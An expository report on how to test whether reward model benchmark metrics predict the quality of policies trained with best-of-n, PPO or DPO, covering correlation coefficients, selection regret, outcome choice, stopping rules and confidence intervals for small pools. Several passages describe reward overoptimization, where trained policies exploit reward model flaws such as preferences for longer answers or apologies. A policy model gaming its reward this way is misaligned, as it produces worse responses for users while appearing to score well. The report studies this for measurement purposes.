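# Testing whether reward model metrics predict the results of policy training: study design and sample size

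## What does it mean to validate a reward model metric?

A reward model, usually itself a language model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers use these numbers to train another language model, called the policy, because people cannot grade every response it produces during training. The policy's quality depends partly on the reward model, so a developer choosing among several reward models wants to know which one will produce the best policy.

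The direct way to find out which reward model produces the best policy is to train one policy with each and compare the results, but this takes a lot of computation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) needed about 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days) to train a single policy of 6.7 billion parameters. Many research groups therefore score the reward model itself, using a metric that takes little computation. The most common metric is accuracy in picking the better of two responses.

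A reward model metric is useful to the developer only if it predicts the outcome, which is the measured quality of the trained policy. A validation study tests this by measuring the metric and the outcome for several reward models and checking whether the two correlate. Findings conflict: *ToolRM* (2025) reports strong agreement for its own benchmark, while *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) cites several studies in which accuracy matched training results poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this mismatch the "proxy gap".

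### How a reward model learns from preference pairs

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better response. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a common way to collect them. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking yielded a set of pairs (six from four responses, 36 from nine). The developers then took a language model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained the model until preferred responses tended to score higher.

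The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. A raw score of 3 from one reward model therefore can't be compared directly with a raw score of 3 from another. Accuracy avoids this problem because it only counts the pairs in which the better response received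 the higher score.

Perfect accuracy on human preferences is not a realistic target. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models were 69.6% accurate at predicting the choices of labellers whose data they had not been trained on.

### Three ways to use a reward model

**Best-of-n** uses a reward model without training the policy. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Studying this method takes little compute because researchers can generate the responses once and score the same responses with any number of reward models.

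**Proximal policy optimization (PPO)** is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy usually starts as a model that already imitates good example answers. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of high-scoring responses in small steps. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score, so that the algorithm maximizes

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

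Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives response y, π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets β to 0.05. At that value, a response that has become ten times as probable loses about 0.12 points of reward. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer and keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

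**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** does not use reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same penalized objective and shows that its best policy has an exact formula. In that formula, the reward of a response equals β times the logarithm above, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses to the same prompt. This leaves a loss that developers can minimize on preference pairs, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. DPO in this form needs no separate reward model, but a reward model can supply the labels by scoring several responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one, and a lower-scoring response becomes the rejected one. The reward model then affects the policy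 only through those labels.

### Overoptimization

A reward model only approximates what people want, so optimizing against it finds responses that it scores too highly as well as responses that are good. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with increasingly strong optimization against one reward model and asked people to judge the summaries. Quality rose and then fell, an effect called overoptimization, although the reward model predicted further gains. Under the strongest optimization, its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in more detail by replacing the human judges with a large reward model, whose scores, called the gold reward, were treated as the truth. Smaller reward models were trained on its labels and then optimized against. For best-of-n,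 the gain in gold reward followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gain peaked. In these experiments, the KL penalty in PPO acted much like early stopping, in that it stopped the policy sooner on the same curve without raising the curve. Overoptimization is one reason why a reward model can score well on a metric and still produce a poor policy. A benchmark tests the reward model on a fixed set of responses, but training leads the policy toward responses that may be rare or absent in that set.

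### The validation study as a chain

The first widely used benchmark for reward models had a metric but no policy training results to compare it with. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) assembled 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse response. They measured the accuracy of more than 80 models, where random guessing gives 50%. They called linking these scores to usefulness in training a "crucial next step" and said first experiments were under way. Ai2's launch post, *RewardBench* (2024), also left the correlation with trained policies to future work.

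Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took that step a few months later with a new benchmark, presented in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their study shows each link in the chain.

1. Choose a pool. The team took nine popular general-purpose reward models with high RewardBench scores, on the reasoning that these would be the hardest to tell apart. Cost kept the number at nine.
2. Score each reward model with the metric. One of several metrics was accuracy on a set of 16,038 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models.
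3. Obtain one policy per reward model. The starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model labelled its own set of pairs from these responses, and the team trained one policy on each set with DPO. The rest of the training setup stayed the same.
4. Measure each policy. The nine policies went onto Chatbot Arena with some untrained models for comparison, and users cast 12,190 votes in six days. The votes gave each policy an Arena score.
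5. Correlate the metric with the outcome. The team reported a Pearson correlation of 0.77.

In the last step, each of the nine reward models is one data point, consisting of its metric and its outcome. The 16,038 preference pairs make each model's accuracy precise, with a standard error of only about 0.4 percentage points for an accuracy near 65%. The votes do the same for the Arena scores. Adding more preference pairs or votes would not increase the sample size for the correlation, which is nine.

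The sample size is still the number of reward models, even when a study reports many more results. *ToolRM* combined 11 reward models with six response-writing models and five test sets, which makes 330 best-of-n results. Its average correlation of 0.84 still describes only 11 reward models, three of them variants of the paper's own. Some studies use more reward models, mostly where no policy training is needed. Malik and colleagues evaluated 113 reward models with best-of-n but only 17 with PPO. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also used 17, with GRPO, a related algorithm, instead of PPO. The sample-size formulas later in this report show how much certainty such numbers can give.

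### Three correlation coefficients

Studies use one of three coefficients to summarize how well the metric matches the outcome. Each ranges from −1 (perfect opposition) to 1 (perfect agreement), with 0 meaning no association of the kind it measures. A hypothetical pool of five reward models shows how the coefficients differ. The metric is benchmark accuracy, and the outcome is the trained policy's win rate against a fixed opponent.

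| Reward model | Metric (%) | Outcome (%) | Rank by metric | Rank by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 70 | 52 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 75 | 56 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 80 | 58 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 90 | 54 | 1 | 3 |

**Pearson's r** measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The mean metric is 75 and the mean outcome is 52. The calculation multiplies each reward model's difference from the mean metric by its difference from the mean outcome. Model A, for example, is 15 below the mean metric and 12 below the mean outcome, so its product is 180. The five products add up to 240. The squared differences add up to 500 for the metric and 200 for the outcome, so r is 240 / √(500 × 200) = 0.76.

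**Spearman's ρ** is Pearson's coefficient applied to ranks. Without ties, it simplifies to 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of reward models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Models A and B each have the same rank on both measures, the ranks of C and D each differ by one, and the ranks of E differ by two. S is therefore 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

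**Kendall's τ** compares the reward models in pairs. Five models form ten pairs. In eight of them, the model with the higher metric also has the better outcome; the exceptions are E against C and E against D. The coefficient is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs: (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.60. A τ of 0.60 means that the metric orders 80% of the pairs in this pool correctly.

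The three coefficients differ for the same five models, so a τ of 0.60 from one study does not indicate a weaker metric than an r of 0.76 from another. Pearson's r also depends on the distances between models, which ranks ignore. Model A is far below the others on both measures and contributes 180 of the 240 in the numerator of r. Without Model A, r falls to 0.23, ρ to 0.40 and τ to 0.33.

### Selection regret

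A developer who needs one reward model will probably take the one with the highest metric. Selection regret is the loss from that choice, calculated as the outcome of the best reward model in the pool minus the outcome of the chosen one. In the invented table, E has the highest metric and an outcome of 54%, while the best model, D, has an outcome of 58%, so the regret is 4 percentage points. A useful baseline is the average loss from a random choice, which here is 58 − 52 = 6 points. Choosing by the metric, which has a correlation of 0.76, therefore improves on random choice by 2 points on average.

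The results of Frick and colleagues allow the same calculation on real policies. The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B, the best of their nine reward models, had an Arena score of 1216. The average over the nine was about 1190, so a random choice would lose about 26 points on average. Athene-RM-70B also has the highest average accuracy on the tasks with checkable answers, so choosing by that metric gives a regret of zero. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B has the highest accuracy on the programming tasks alone, and its policy scored 1200, a regret of 16. InternLM2-7B-Reward has the highest accuracy on instruction following, and its policy scored 1204, a regret of 12.

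A metric can have zero regret even when its correlation with policy results is imperfect. In this pool, average accuracy identified the best reward model, but it also ranked InternLM2-20B-Reward third, although the policy trained with that model tied for second-lowest. This error would not affect a developer who only needed the best reward model, but a developer choosing between InternLM2-20B-Reward and the smaller version would have picked the wrong one.

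### Screening, ranking and picking

The statement that a metric "predicts downstream performance" can stand for three different claims, and a single correlation coefficient does not separate them.

The most modest claim is that the metric screens out bad reward models. To test it, a study needs a pool that includes bad reward models, a cut-off, and a count of both kinds of error: poor models that pass and good ones that fail. The PPO experiments of Malik and colleagues offer some support, since RewardBench 2 gave a rough signal at the low end of the scale. A high score on an older benchmark does not guarantee that a reward model would pass such a screen. All nine reward models used by Frick and colleagues came from the upper part of RewardBench, yet four of the resulting policies scored slightly below the untrained starting policy, though the differences were within the uncertainty of the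 votes.

Ranking good reward models is harder, because the evidence has to come from within the good group, where differences are small. If a pool mixes good and bad models, the rank correlation can be high just because the metric separates the bad ones from the rest, as model A showed. Malik and colleagues found that a higher benchmark score made almost no difference among good reward models. Their starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks, and reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised it to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable policy trained with DPO. *R-Align* (2026) reports a similar difficulty for accuracy. The reward models in its pool had accuracies between 73% and 76% on one benchmark, and the correlation between accuracy and the results of training was 0.37. A second metric, which also takes the reward model's written reasons into account,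 had a correlation of 0.95 on the same benchmark.

For a developer who can run policy training only once, the most important claim is that the metric picks the best reward model. Selection regret is the right measure of this, but one validation study gives only one pick per metric, and a random choice among nine reward models finds the best about 11% of the time. Convincing evidence would show low regret repeatedly, across different pools of reward models and different starting policies. Existing results give reason for caution. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), RewardBench scores tracked the overall quality of reward models, but a higher score did not reliably produce a better policy, and a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. Malik and colleagues found that several top scorers on their own benchmark improved the policy little when it came from a different base or fine-tuned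 model than the reward model did. They advise developers to retrain the leading reward model in their own setup, using its recipe, instead of downloading it.

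## Which downstream outcome should the metric predict?

The correlation between a metric and a downstream outcome depends on the outcome as much as on the metric. Malik and colleagues' benchmark correlated much more strongly with best-of-n results than with PPO results. Even when the optimization method is fixed, researchers can measure a policy's quality in several ways, which differ in cost and in the errors they introduce.

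### Five ways to score a policy

Human votes are the most direct measure of whether people prefer the new policy's answers, which is what most developers want to know. They are also the most expensive outcome, because policies trained with good reward models differ little and small differences take many votes to detect. In the experiment of Frick and colleagues, about 2,000 comparisons per policy left each Arena score uncertain by roughly 10 points either way, while the nine scores spanned only 44 points. Votes can also be biased. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that users tend to prefer longer answers and that reward models can pick up the same bias, which is why many evaluations now correct for length.

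Model judges replace the voters with a language model. They cost far less, but a policy can raise its score by exploiting the judge's biases. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a 7-billion-parameter reward model appeared to raise scores on ArenaHard, a model-judged test of difficult prompts, mainly by making answers longer. Answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. An even cheaper substitute compares each answer with a reference answer. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogues, selected responses by best-of-n and used BERTScore, an automatic similarity score, to measure how closely they resembled those of real counsellors. PRMB's rank correlation with this outcome was 0.70, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. Such a score penalizes a good reply that takes a different approach from the counsellor's, so neither figure shows which reward model would help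 clients most.

Benchmark averages combine the policy's results on several standard tests. They are easy to compute once the policy exists, but they can include tasks on which the reward model hardly affects results. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, training with the 72-billion-parameter reward model instead of the smaller one improved results on a mathematics competition by around 3%, while coding results differed by less than 1%. Including many tasks like the coding ones would dilute the differences that the metric is supposed to predict. *Personalized RewardBench* also argues that general question-answering tests and judges without tailored criteria provide only indirect evidence of quality.

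Tasks with verifiable answers need no judge. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the policy's code against tests. This check is objective and takes few resources, but it covers only tasks with checkable answers and doesn't measure how well the policy explains them. Lucky guesses also count as correct, so Frick and colleagues discarded most prompts on which fewer than 10% of the sampled responses were right.

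Gao and colleagues used gold reward because human labels were too expensive for fitting their curves, which takes many measurements of small effects. A gold model can score any number of responses, but generating and scoring many of them still takes a lot of computation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and score them. The main weakness of gold reward is that the gold model is imperfect, so people may still dislike the responses of a policy that scores well on it.

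### Circularity and contamination

A validation study is circular if the judge or gold model shares training data or biases with the reward models in the pool, or with the source of the benchmark's labels. For example, if the benchmark's labels and the judge both favour long answers, a reward model that favours them will score well on the benchmark, and its policy will score well with the judge, even if the answers are no better. If this shared bias accounts for 30% of the variance in the metric and 30% of the variance in the outcome, it alone produces a correlation of 0.30 between them.

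Using two judges doesn't solve the problem if they have the same origins. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), newly trained reward models each chose the best of eight responses, and two public reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scored the choices. Judging by their names, both descend from Llama 3.1, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between judges of different lineages. *EnGRICH* (2026), which compares four ways of training a reward model, takes the safer approach of using evaluators that are independent of the reward models used to train the policies.

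Contamination arises when the metric and the outcome share prompts. The correlation then shows that the metric predicts results on those prompts, but it may be weak evidence about new ones. Malik and colleagues checked their benchmark's prompts against twenty widely used evaluations and made sure that none overlapped. Training prompts can create a milder form of the problem. Frick and colleagues drew 7,000 of their 8,000 training prompts from the same collection of Chatbot Arena votes that supplied the benchmark's preference pairs. Their metric may therefore predict the results of their own training better than those of a developer who uses different prompts.

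### When to measure the policy

A policy changes throughout training, so its measured quality depends on when researchers stop. They can measure the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) after a fixed amount of training, report the best of several checkpoints, or compare all policies at the same KL divergence from the starting policy.

These stopping rules can rank the same reward models differently. In a hypothetical example, reward models A and B both follow the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues, d(α − βd) with d = √KL. A has α = 1.2 and β = 0.3, and B has α = 0.8 and β = 0.15.

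| Stopping rule | Gain with A | Gain with B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed KL divergence of 1 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Best point on the curve | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| End of the curve, at a KL divergence of 9 | 0.90 | 1.05 |

A wins under the first two rules, and B wins under the third. A metric that correctly rates B as more robust to heavy optimization would therefore look wrong in a study that reported the best point.

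Reporting the best checkpoint hides late overoptimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with an exact calculation that uses five possible outputs with known true rewards and a flawed reward function. As optimization against the flawed function gets stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. The best-checkpoint rule would record about 0.67, and the final-checkpoint rule would record 0.40.

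Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint for each PPO policy, over a variety of training settings. This could be one reason their decent and good reward models seemed to work equally well. Choosing the best checkpoint also exaggerates quality because it favors lucky measurements. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another.

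Measuring performance at the final checkpoint captures any late decline, but the result depends on the length of training. Coste and colleagues normally trained for 3,000 PPO steps, but extended this to 6,000 for their largest reward models because the policy improved more slowly. If the number of steps is fixed, a reward model can look poor either because its policy needs more training or because its policy has already passed its peak.

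A fixed KL divergence compares policies that have moved equally far from the initial policy, but it works only within one algorithm. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. They also point out that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, which raises the divergence without changing quality.

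Researchers can use any of the three rules if they evaluate the policy at regular intervals during training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) evaluated policies every 300 steps on 2,000 held-out instructions. With scores from throughout training, researchers can report the final score, the best score and the drop between them.

### Ten reward models that take turns as gold

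*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used gold reward to test whether accuracy predicts policy quality. The study combined eight public datasets into 112,400 preference pairs, set some aside for validation, and made ten versions of the training data, each with a different share of labels flipped so that the worse response was marked as better. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each version produced ten reward models.

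Each of the ten reward models served once as gold, with the other nine as proxies, which made 90 proxy–gold pairs. A proxy's accuracy was the share of RewardBench response pairs on which it agreed with the gold model. The team then optimized one starting policy, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against each reward model, once with best-of-n, using 1,280 responses per prompt, and once with PPO, without a KL penalty. The prompts also came from RewardBench.

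The outcome was the normalised drop ratio:

NDR = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

J is the average gold reward of a policy. The starting policy is π₀, the policy optimized against the proxy is π, and the policy optimized against the gold model with the same settings is π\*. If their average gold rewards are 1.0, 2.2 and 3.0, the ratio is (2.2 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 0.6, so optimizing against the proxy achieved 60% of the gain from optimizing against the gold model. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better, and a negative one means that optimization made the policy worse. The ratio removes the arbitrary zero point and scale of each gold model's scores, which makes results for different gold models comparable. It becomes unstable if optimizing against the gold model brings little gain, because the denominator is then close to zero.

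Wen and colleagues originally defined the outcome as regret at a fixed KL divergence, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy possible within that divergence. They replaced it with the ratio because nobody can compute the best possible policy and because KL divergence is hard to control.

| Agreement between accuracy and the drop ratio | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.753 | 0.610 |
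| Kendall's τ | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Pearson's r | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

The last row measures how well accuracy picks out the best reward model. For each gold model, the calculation takes the proxy with the highest accuracy, finds the rank of its policy among the nine, and divides 1 by that rank. Always picking the best would give an average of 1, and choosing at random about 0.31. Accuracy was therefore a useful guide, but the most accurate proxy was often not the best reward model, especially for PPO.

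**More responses per prompt.** The next experiment used newly generated responses to the same prompts. With two responses per prompt, accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.635 with the outcome for best-of-n and 0.642 for PPO. With five, the correlations were 0.656 and 0.671. These gains are smaller than the variation between random draws of two responses, which was about 0.04 to 0.05. Using five responses cut that variation by more than half, so the main benefit was a steadier metric. For a fixed total number of responses, adding responses per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts. For a fixed number of human comparisons, the advantage remained for best-of-n but was not significant for PPO.

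**Different prompts.** As GPT-4o reworded a growing share of the benchmark's prompts while keeping their meaning, the correlation between accuracy and downstream results fell steadily for PPO and changed less for best-of-n. The topic of the prompts also mattered. For best-of-n, results on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.610 with accuracy on mathematics, but at most 0.343 with accuracy on any other category. For PPO, the correlation with mathematics accuracy was only 0.145. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO training.

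Raising the KL penalty from 0 to 0.05 increased the Spearman correlation for PPO from 0.484 to 0.669, but the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.516 to 0.396. Accuracy therefore became better at ranking the reward models overall but worse at picking the best one. These estimates are also unstable, since the main results report a correlation of 0.610 rather than 0.484 for the same ten reward models and apparently the same penalty-free setting.

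The team also examined why accuracy falls short. If a proxy's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy determines how much gold reward each point of proxy reward brings. Their equations simplify to cos²(180° × (1 − accuracy)), which is half a point at 75% accuracy. The best-of-n results included outliers from this relationship. Under strong optimization, gold reward hardly declined when the gold model was trained with no flipped labels, but when it was trained with 15% of labels flipped, gold reward declined for nearly every proxy, including some with similar accuracy.

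### Why 90 pairs are not 90 observations

The 90 proxy–gold pairs come from only ten reward models and, for each optimization method, ten policies. Each reward model appears in 18 pairs, nine times as proxy and nine times as gold. If one PPO run goes badly, it distorts the numerator of nine ratios and the denominator of nine others. There are also at most 45 distinct accuracies, because swapping the proxy and gold models doesn't change how often they agree.

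The flipping procedure makes the pairs even less independent. Wen and colleagues arranged the flips so that the disagreement between two training sets equals the difference between their flipped shares, so the ten sets lie on a single scale from clean to noisy. Treating the pairs as 90 independent observations would make a confidence interval about a third as wide as one based on ten, because the width shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size.

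Random flipping also leaves out the errors that matter most in practice, because it weakens a reward model's preferences without teaching it a specific wrong one. Natural errors are often systematic. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, an error that a policy can exploit on almost any prompt. The ten reward models also shared a base model, so a bias inherited from it would appear in both the proxy and gold models and would not count as an error.

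Wen and colleagues got different results when they repeated the best-of-n experiment with two other pools of reward models. The reward models in the first pool were built on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and those in the second were trained on different amounts of data. The correlation was significantly lower in the second pool, possibly because its reward models were so similar.

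### Using the degree of overoptimization as an outcome

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 publicly available reward models instead of creating artificial ones. They chose mathematics because correct answers provide an objective outcome. Besides measuring the accuracy of policies obtained with best-of-64 and PPO, they defined a degree of overoptimization, γ:

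γ = area between the proxy and gold curves / area under the gold curve

The two curves show how reward changes as best-of-n optimization increases, up to 1,024 responses per problem. When γ is 0, the curves coincide. The team calculated γ once with another reward model as the gold reward and once with the correctness of the selected answer. Each calculation requires scoring more than 500,000 responses per reward model, so the team looked for a benchmark that would track γ with less computation.

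Kim and colleagues compared 16 benchmark designs, which differed in the source and number of correct and wrong responses and in the scoring. Under strict scoring, a reward model passes a problem only if it ranks every correct response above every wrong one. Pairwise scoring gives credit for each correct–wrong pair ranked in the right order. The table shows r², the square of Pearson's correlation, for one of the two starting policies, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B. The γ column uses answer correctness and comes from the paper. The other two are calculated from the scores the paper published for each reward model.

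| Benchmark design | r² with γ | r² with best-of-64 | r² with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: human solution against a GPT-4 error | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Three styles of a correct GPT-4o answer against three styles of a wrong one, pairwise | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| One correct answer against one wrong answer from a random model | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Three correct against three wrong answers from various models, strict | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
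| The same six answers, pairwise | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The RewardBench design failed largely because its correct and wrong responses looked different. The correct solutions were written by humans and averaged 219 tokens (words or parts of words), while the wrong ones were machine-written and averaged 407, so a reward model could score well by preferring short answers. One small reward model scored 95.1% on this design but 20.2% after GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions step by step. Responses from several models worked better than restyled versions of one response because they covered a wider range of correct and wrong answers.

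In the last two rows, the design closest to γ was not the best predictor of PPO results. Kim and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and advise against building a benchmark solely to match γ. A simpler explanation is that their γ comes from best-of-n on the same 500 problems as the best-of-64 outcome, so a design that tracks one will usually track the other. Strict scoring suits best-of-n, where only the top response counts, while pairwise scoring is a better fit for PPO, which learns from the scores of many responses.

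The evidence for this difference is weak. Only ten reward models had PPO results with this policy, ranging from 26.0% to 30.2%. The standard error of a single score on 500 problems is about 2 percentage points, although some of this error cancels because every policy is tested on the same problems. Best-of-64 results ranged much more widely, from 26.2% to 56.2%. Leaving out the reward model that served as gold raises the strict design's r² with PPO from 0.74 to 0.79, while the pairwise design stays at 0.83. With the other starting policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the corresponding figures are 0.78 and 0.82.

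Circularity and contamination were both possible, but they seem to have had little effect. The pool included the gold reward model, whose γ was 0 by definition. Removing it lowers the strict design's r² with the gold-based γ only from 0.88 to 0.85. The benchmark designs and the main outcome used the same problems, but the strict design's r² with best-of-64 was still 0.93 on 390 separate problems from the Chinese college entrance exam.

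A further test on safety prompts, in which GPT-4o-mini judged whether the policy had refused a request, gave less clear results. The new design reached a Spearman correlation above 0.6 across nine reward models, but r² was not significant, which Kim and colleagues attribute to unstable judgements.

### Matching the outcome to the claim

To show that a metric helps developers choose a reward model for best-of-n, a study needs best-of-n results, preferably at the number of responses the developers plan to use. These results cannot support a claim about PPO, as the two right-hand columns of the last table show. For that claim, the study must train policies with PPO, even if the cost limits how many reward models it can include.

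If the claim is that people will prefer the resulting policy, human votes are the appropriate outcome. A model judge can reduce the cost if it comes from a different model family than the reward models and researchers check its judgments against human votes on some of the policies. For claims about mathematics or programming, accuracy on new problems with verifiable answers is cheaper to measure and more objective than human votes or a model judge's ratings. A benchmark average suits a claim about general ability, as long as researchers also report the score on each task.

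Gold reward is best for studying how a metric relates to overoptimization, because researchers can control the reward models' errors and measure the whole overoptimization curve. The gold model should not be one of the reward models being tested, and it should have a different lineage from them. Even then, a strong correlation among artificially damaged reward models does not show that the metric works for the reward models developers use.

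The study's stopping rule should match the developer's practice. A developer who evaluates checkpoints during training and keeps the best one needs a metric that predicts how well the best checkpoint performs. If the developer trains for a fixed number of steps without such checks, the metric should predict the final checkpoint's performance, and one that doesn't reflect overoptimization late in training could lead the developer to choose the wrong reward model.

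## How many reward models does a correlation need?

A validation study measures the correlation in its own pool, but developers want to know whether the metric works for reward models outside that pool. Another pool of the same size could give a very different correlation. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, showed this for general language model benchmarks. They drew random groups of models and checked how well pairs of benchmarks agreed on the ranking of each group. With the smallest groups, the standard deviation of Kendall's τ approached 0.25, so two benchmarks with a typical τ of 0.60 could easily show 0.35 or 0.85. They recommend using at least ten models. We can use standard formulas to calculate how much a pool of any size can establish.

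### Calculating a confidence interval

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true correlation in 95% of samples. Adding and subtracting about two standard deviations of r works badly for correlations. The standard deviation of r across samples is roughly (1 − R²)/√n, which depends on the unknown true correlation R. The distribution of r is also lopsided when R is near 1, because r can't exceed 1.

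The statistician Ronald Fisher solved both problems by transforming r with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, atanh. A transformation multiplies a small spread by its slope, and the slope of atanh at R is 1/(1 − R²), which makes the spread the same for every R. The standard deviation of atanh(r) is about 1/√n, and 1/√(n − 3) is more accurate in small samples.

The calculation has four steps. The example uses the result of Frick and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.77 across nine reward models.

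1. Transform the correlation: z = atanh r = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.77/0.23) = 1.02.
2. Calculate the standard error: 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√6 = 0.41.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 0.22 to 1.82.
4. Transform both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1), which gives 0.22 to 0.95.

The results from nine policies and 12,190 human votes are therefore consistent with anything from almost no predictive power to almost perfect prediction. The table gives the interval for other correlations and pool sizes.

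| Observed r | 6 models | 10 models | 17 models | 30 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.68 to 0.89 | −0.41 to 0.78 | −0.21 to 0.68 | −0.07 to 0.60 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| 0.5 | −0.52 to 0.93 | −0.19 to 0.86 | 0.03 to 0.79 | 0.17 to 0.73 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 0.7 | −0.26 to 0.96 | 0.13 to 0.92 | 0.33 to 0.88 | 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 to 0.99 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.74 to 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

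With six reward models, the true correlation could still be zero or negative even if the observed one is 0.7. With ten, an observed correlation of 0.7 is enough to conclude that the true one is positive, but not to estimate its size precisely. Even with seventeen, the largest number with reinforcement learning results among the studies described so far, the range for the true correlation would be 0.33 to 0.88.

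These intervals rest on assumptions that validation studies rarely meet. The formula treats the reward models as independent draws from one population, so a pool with several closely related models contains less information than its size suggests. It also assumes that the metric and the outcome follow a joint normal distribution. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, report that extreme values in either variable can seriously distort the result, and they repeat earlier advice to use Fisher's interval only with 25 or more observations. The table is therefore a rough guide for pools of six to 17 reward models.

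Rank correlations need a slightly different standard error. For Spearman's ρ, Bonett and Wright recommend √((1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3)), which increases with the strength of the correlation. A ρ of 0.7 has an interval of −0.38 to 0.97 with six models, 0.04 to 0.93 with ten and 0.28 to 0.90 with 17. Bonett and Wright tested this formula in simulations with at least 20 observations, so its accuracy with fewer models is uncertain.

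For Kendall's τ, the standard error is √(0.437/(n − 4)), which gives narrower intervals. However, a given τ also indicates a stronger relationship than a Pearson correlation of the same size. In normally distributed data, a τ of 0.7 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.89.

### The exact permutation test

With a small pool of reward models, a researcher can use an exact test that doesn't assume a normal distribution. If the metric is unrelated to the outcome, every ordering of the outcomes is equally likely. Six reward models have 6! = 720 possible orderings, so the researcher can list them all, calculate ρ for each, and count how many reach the observed value.

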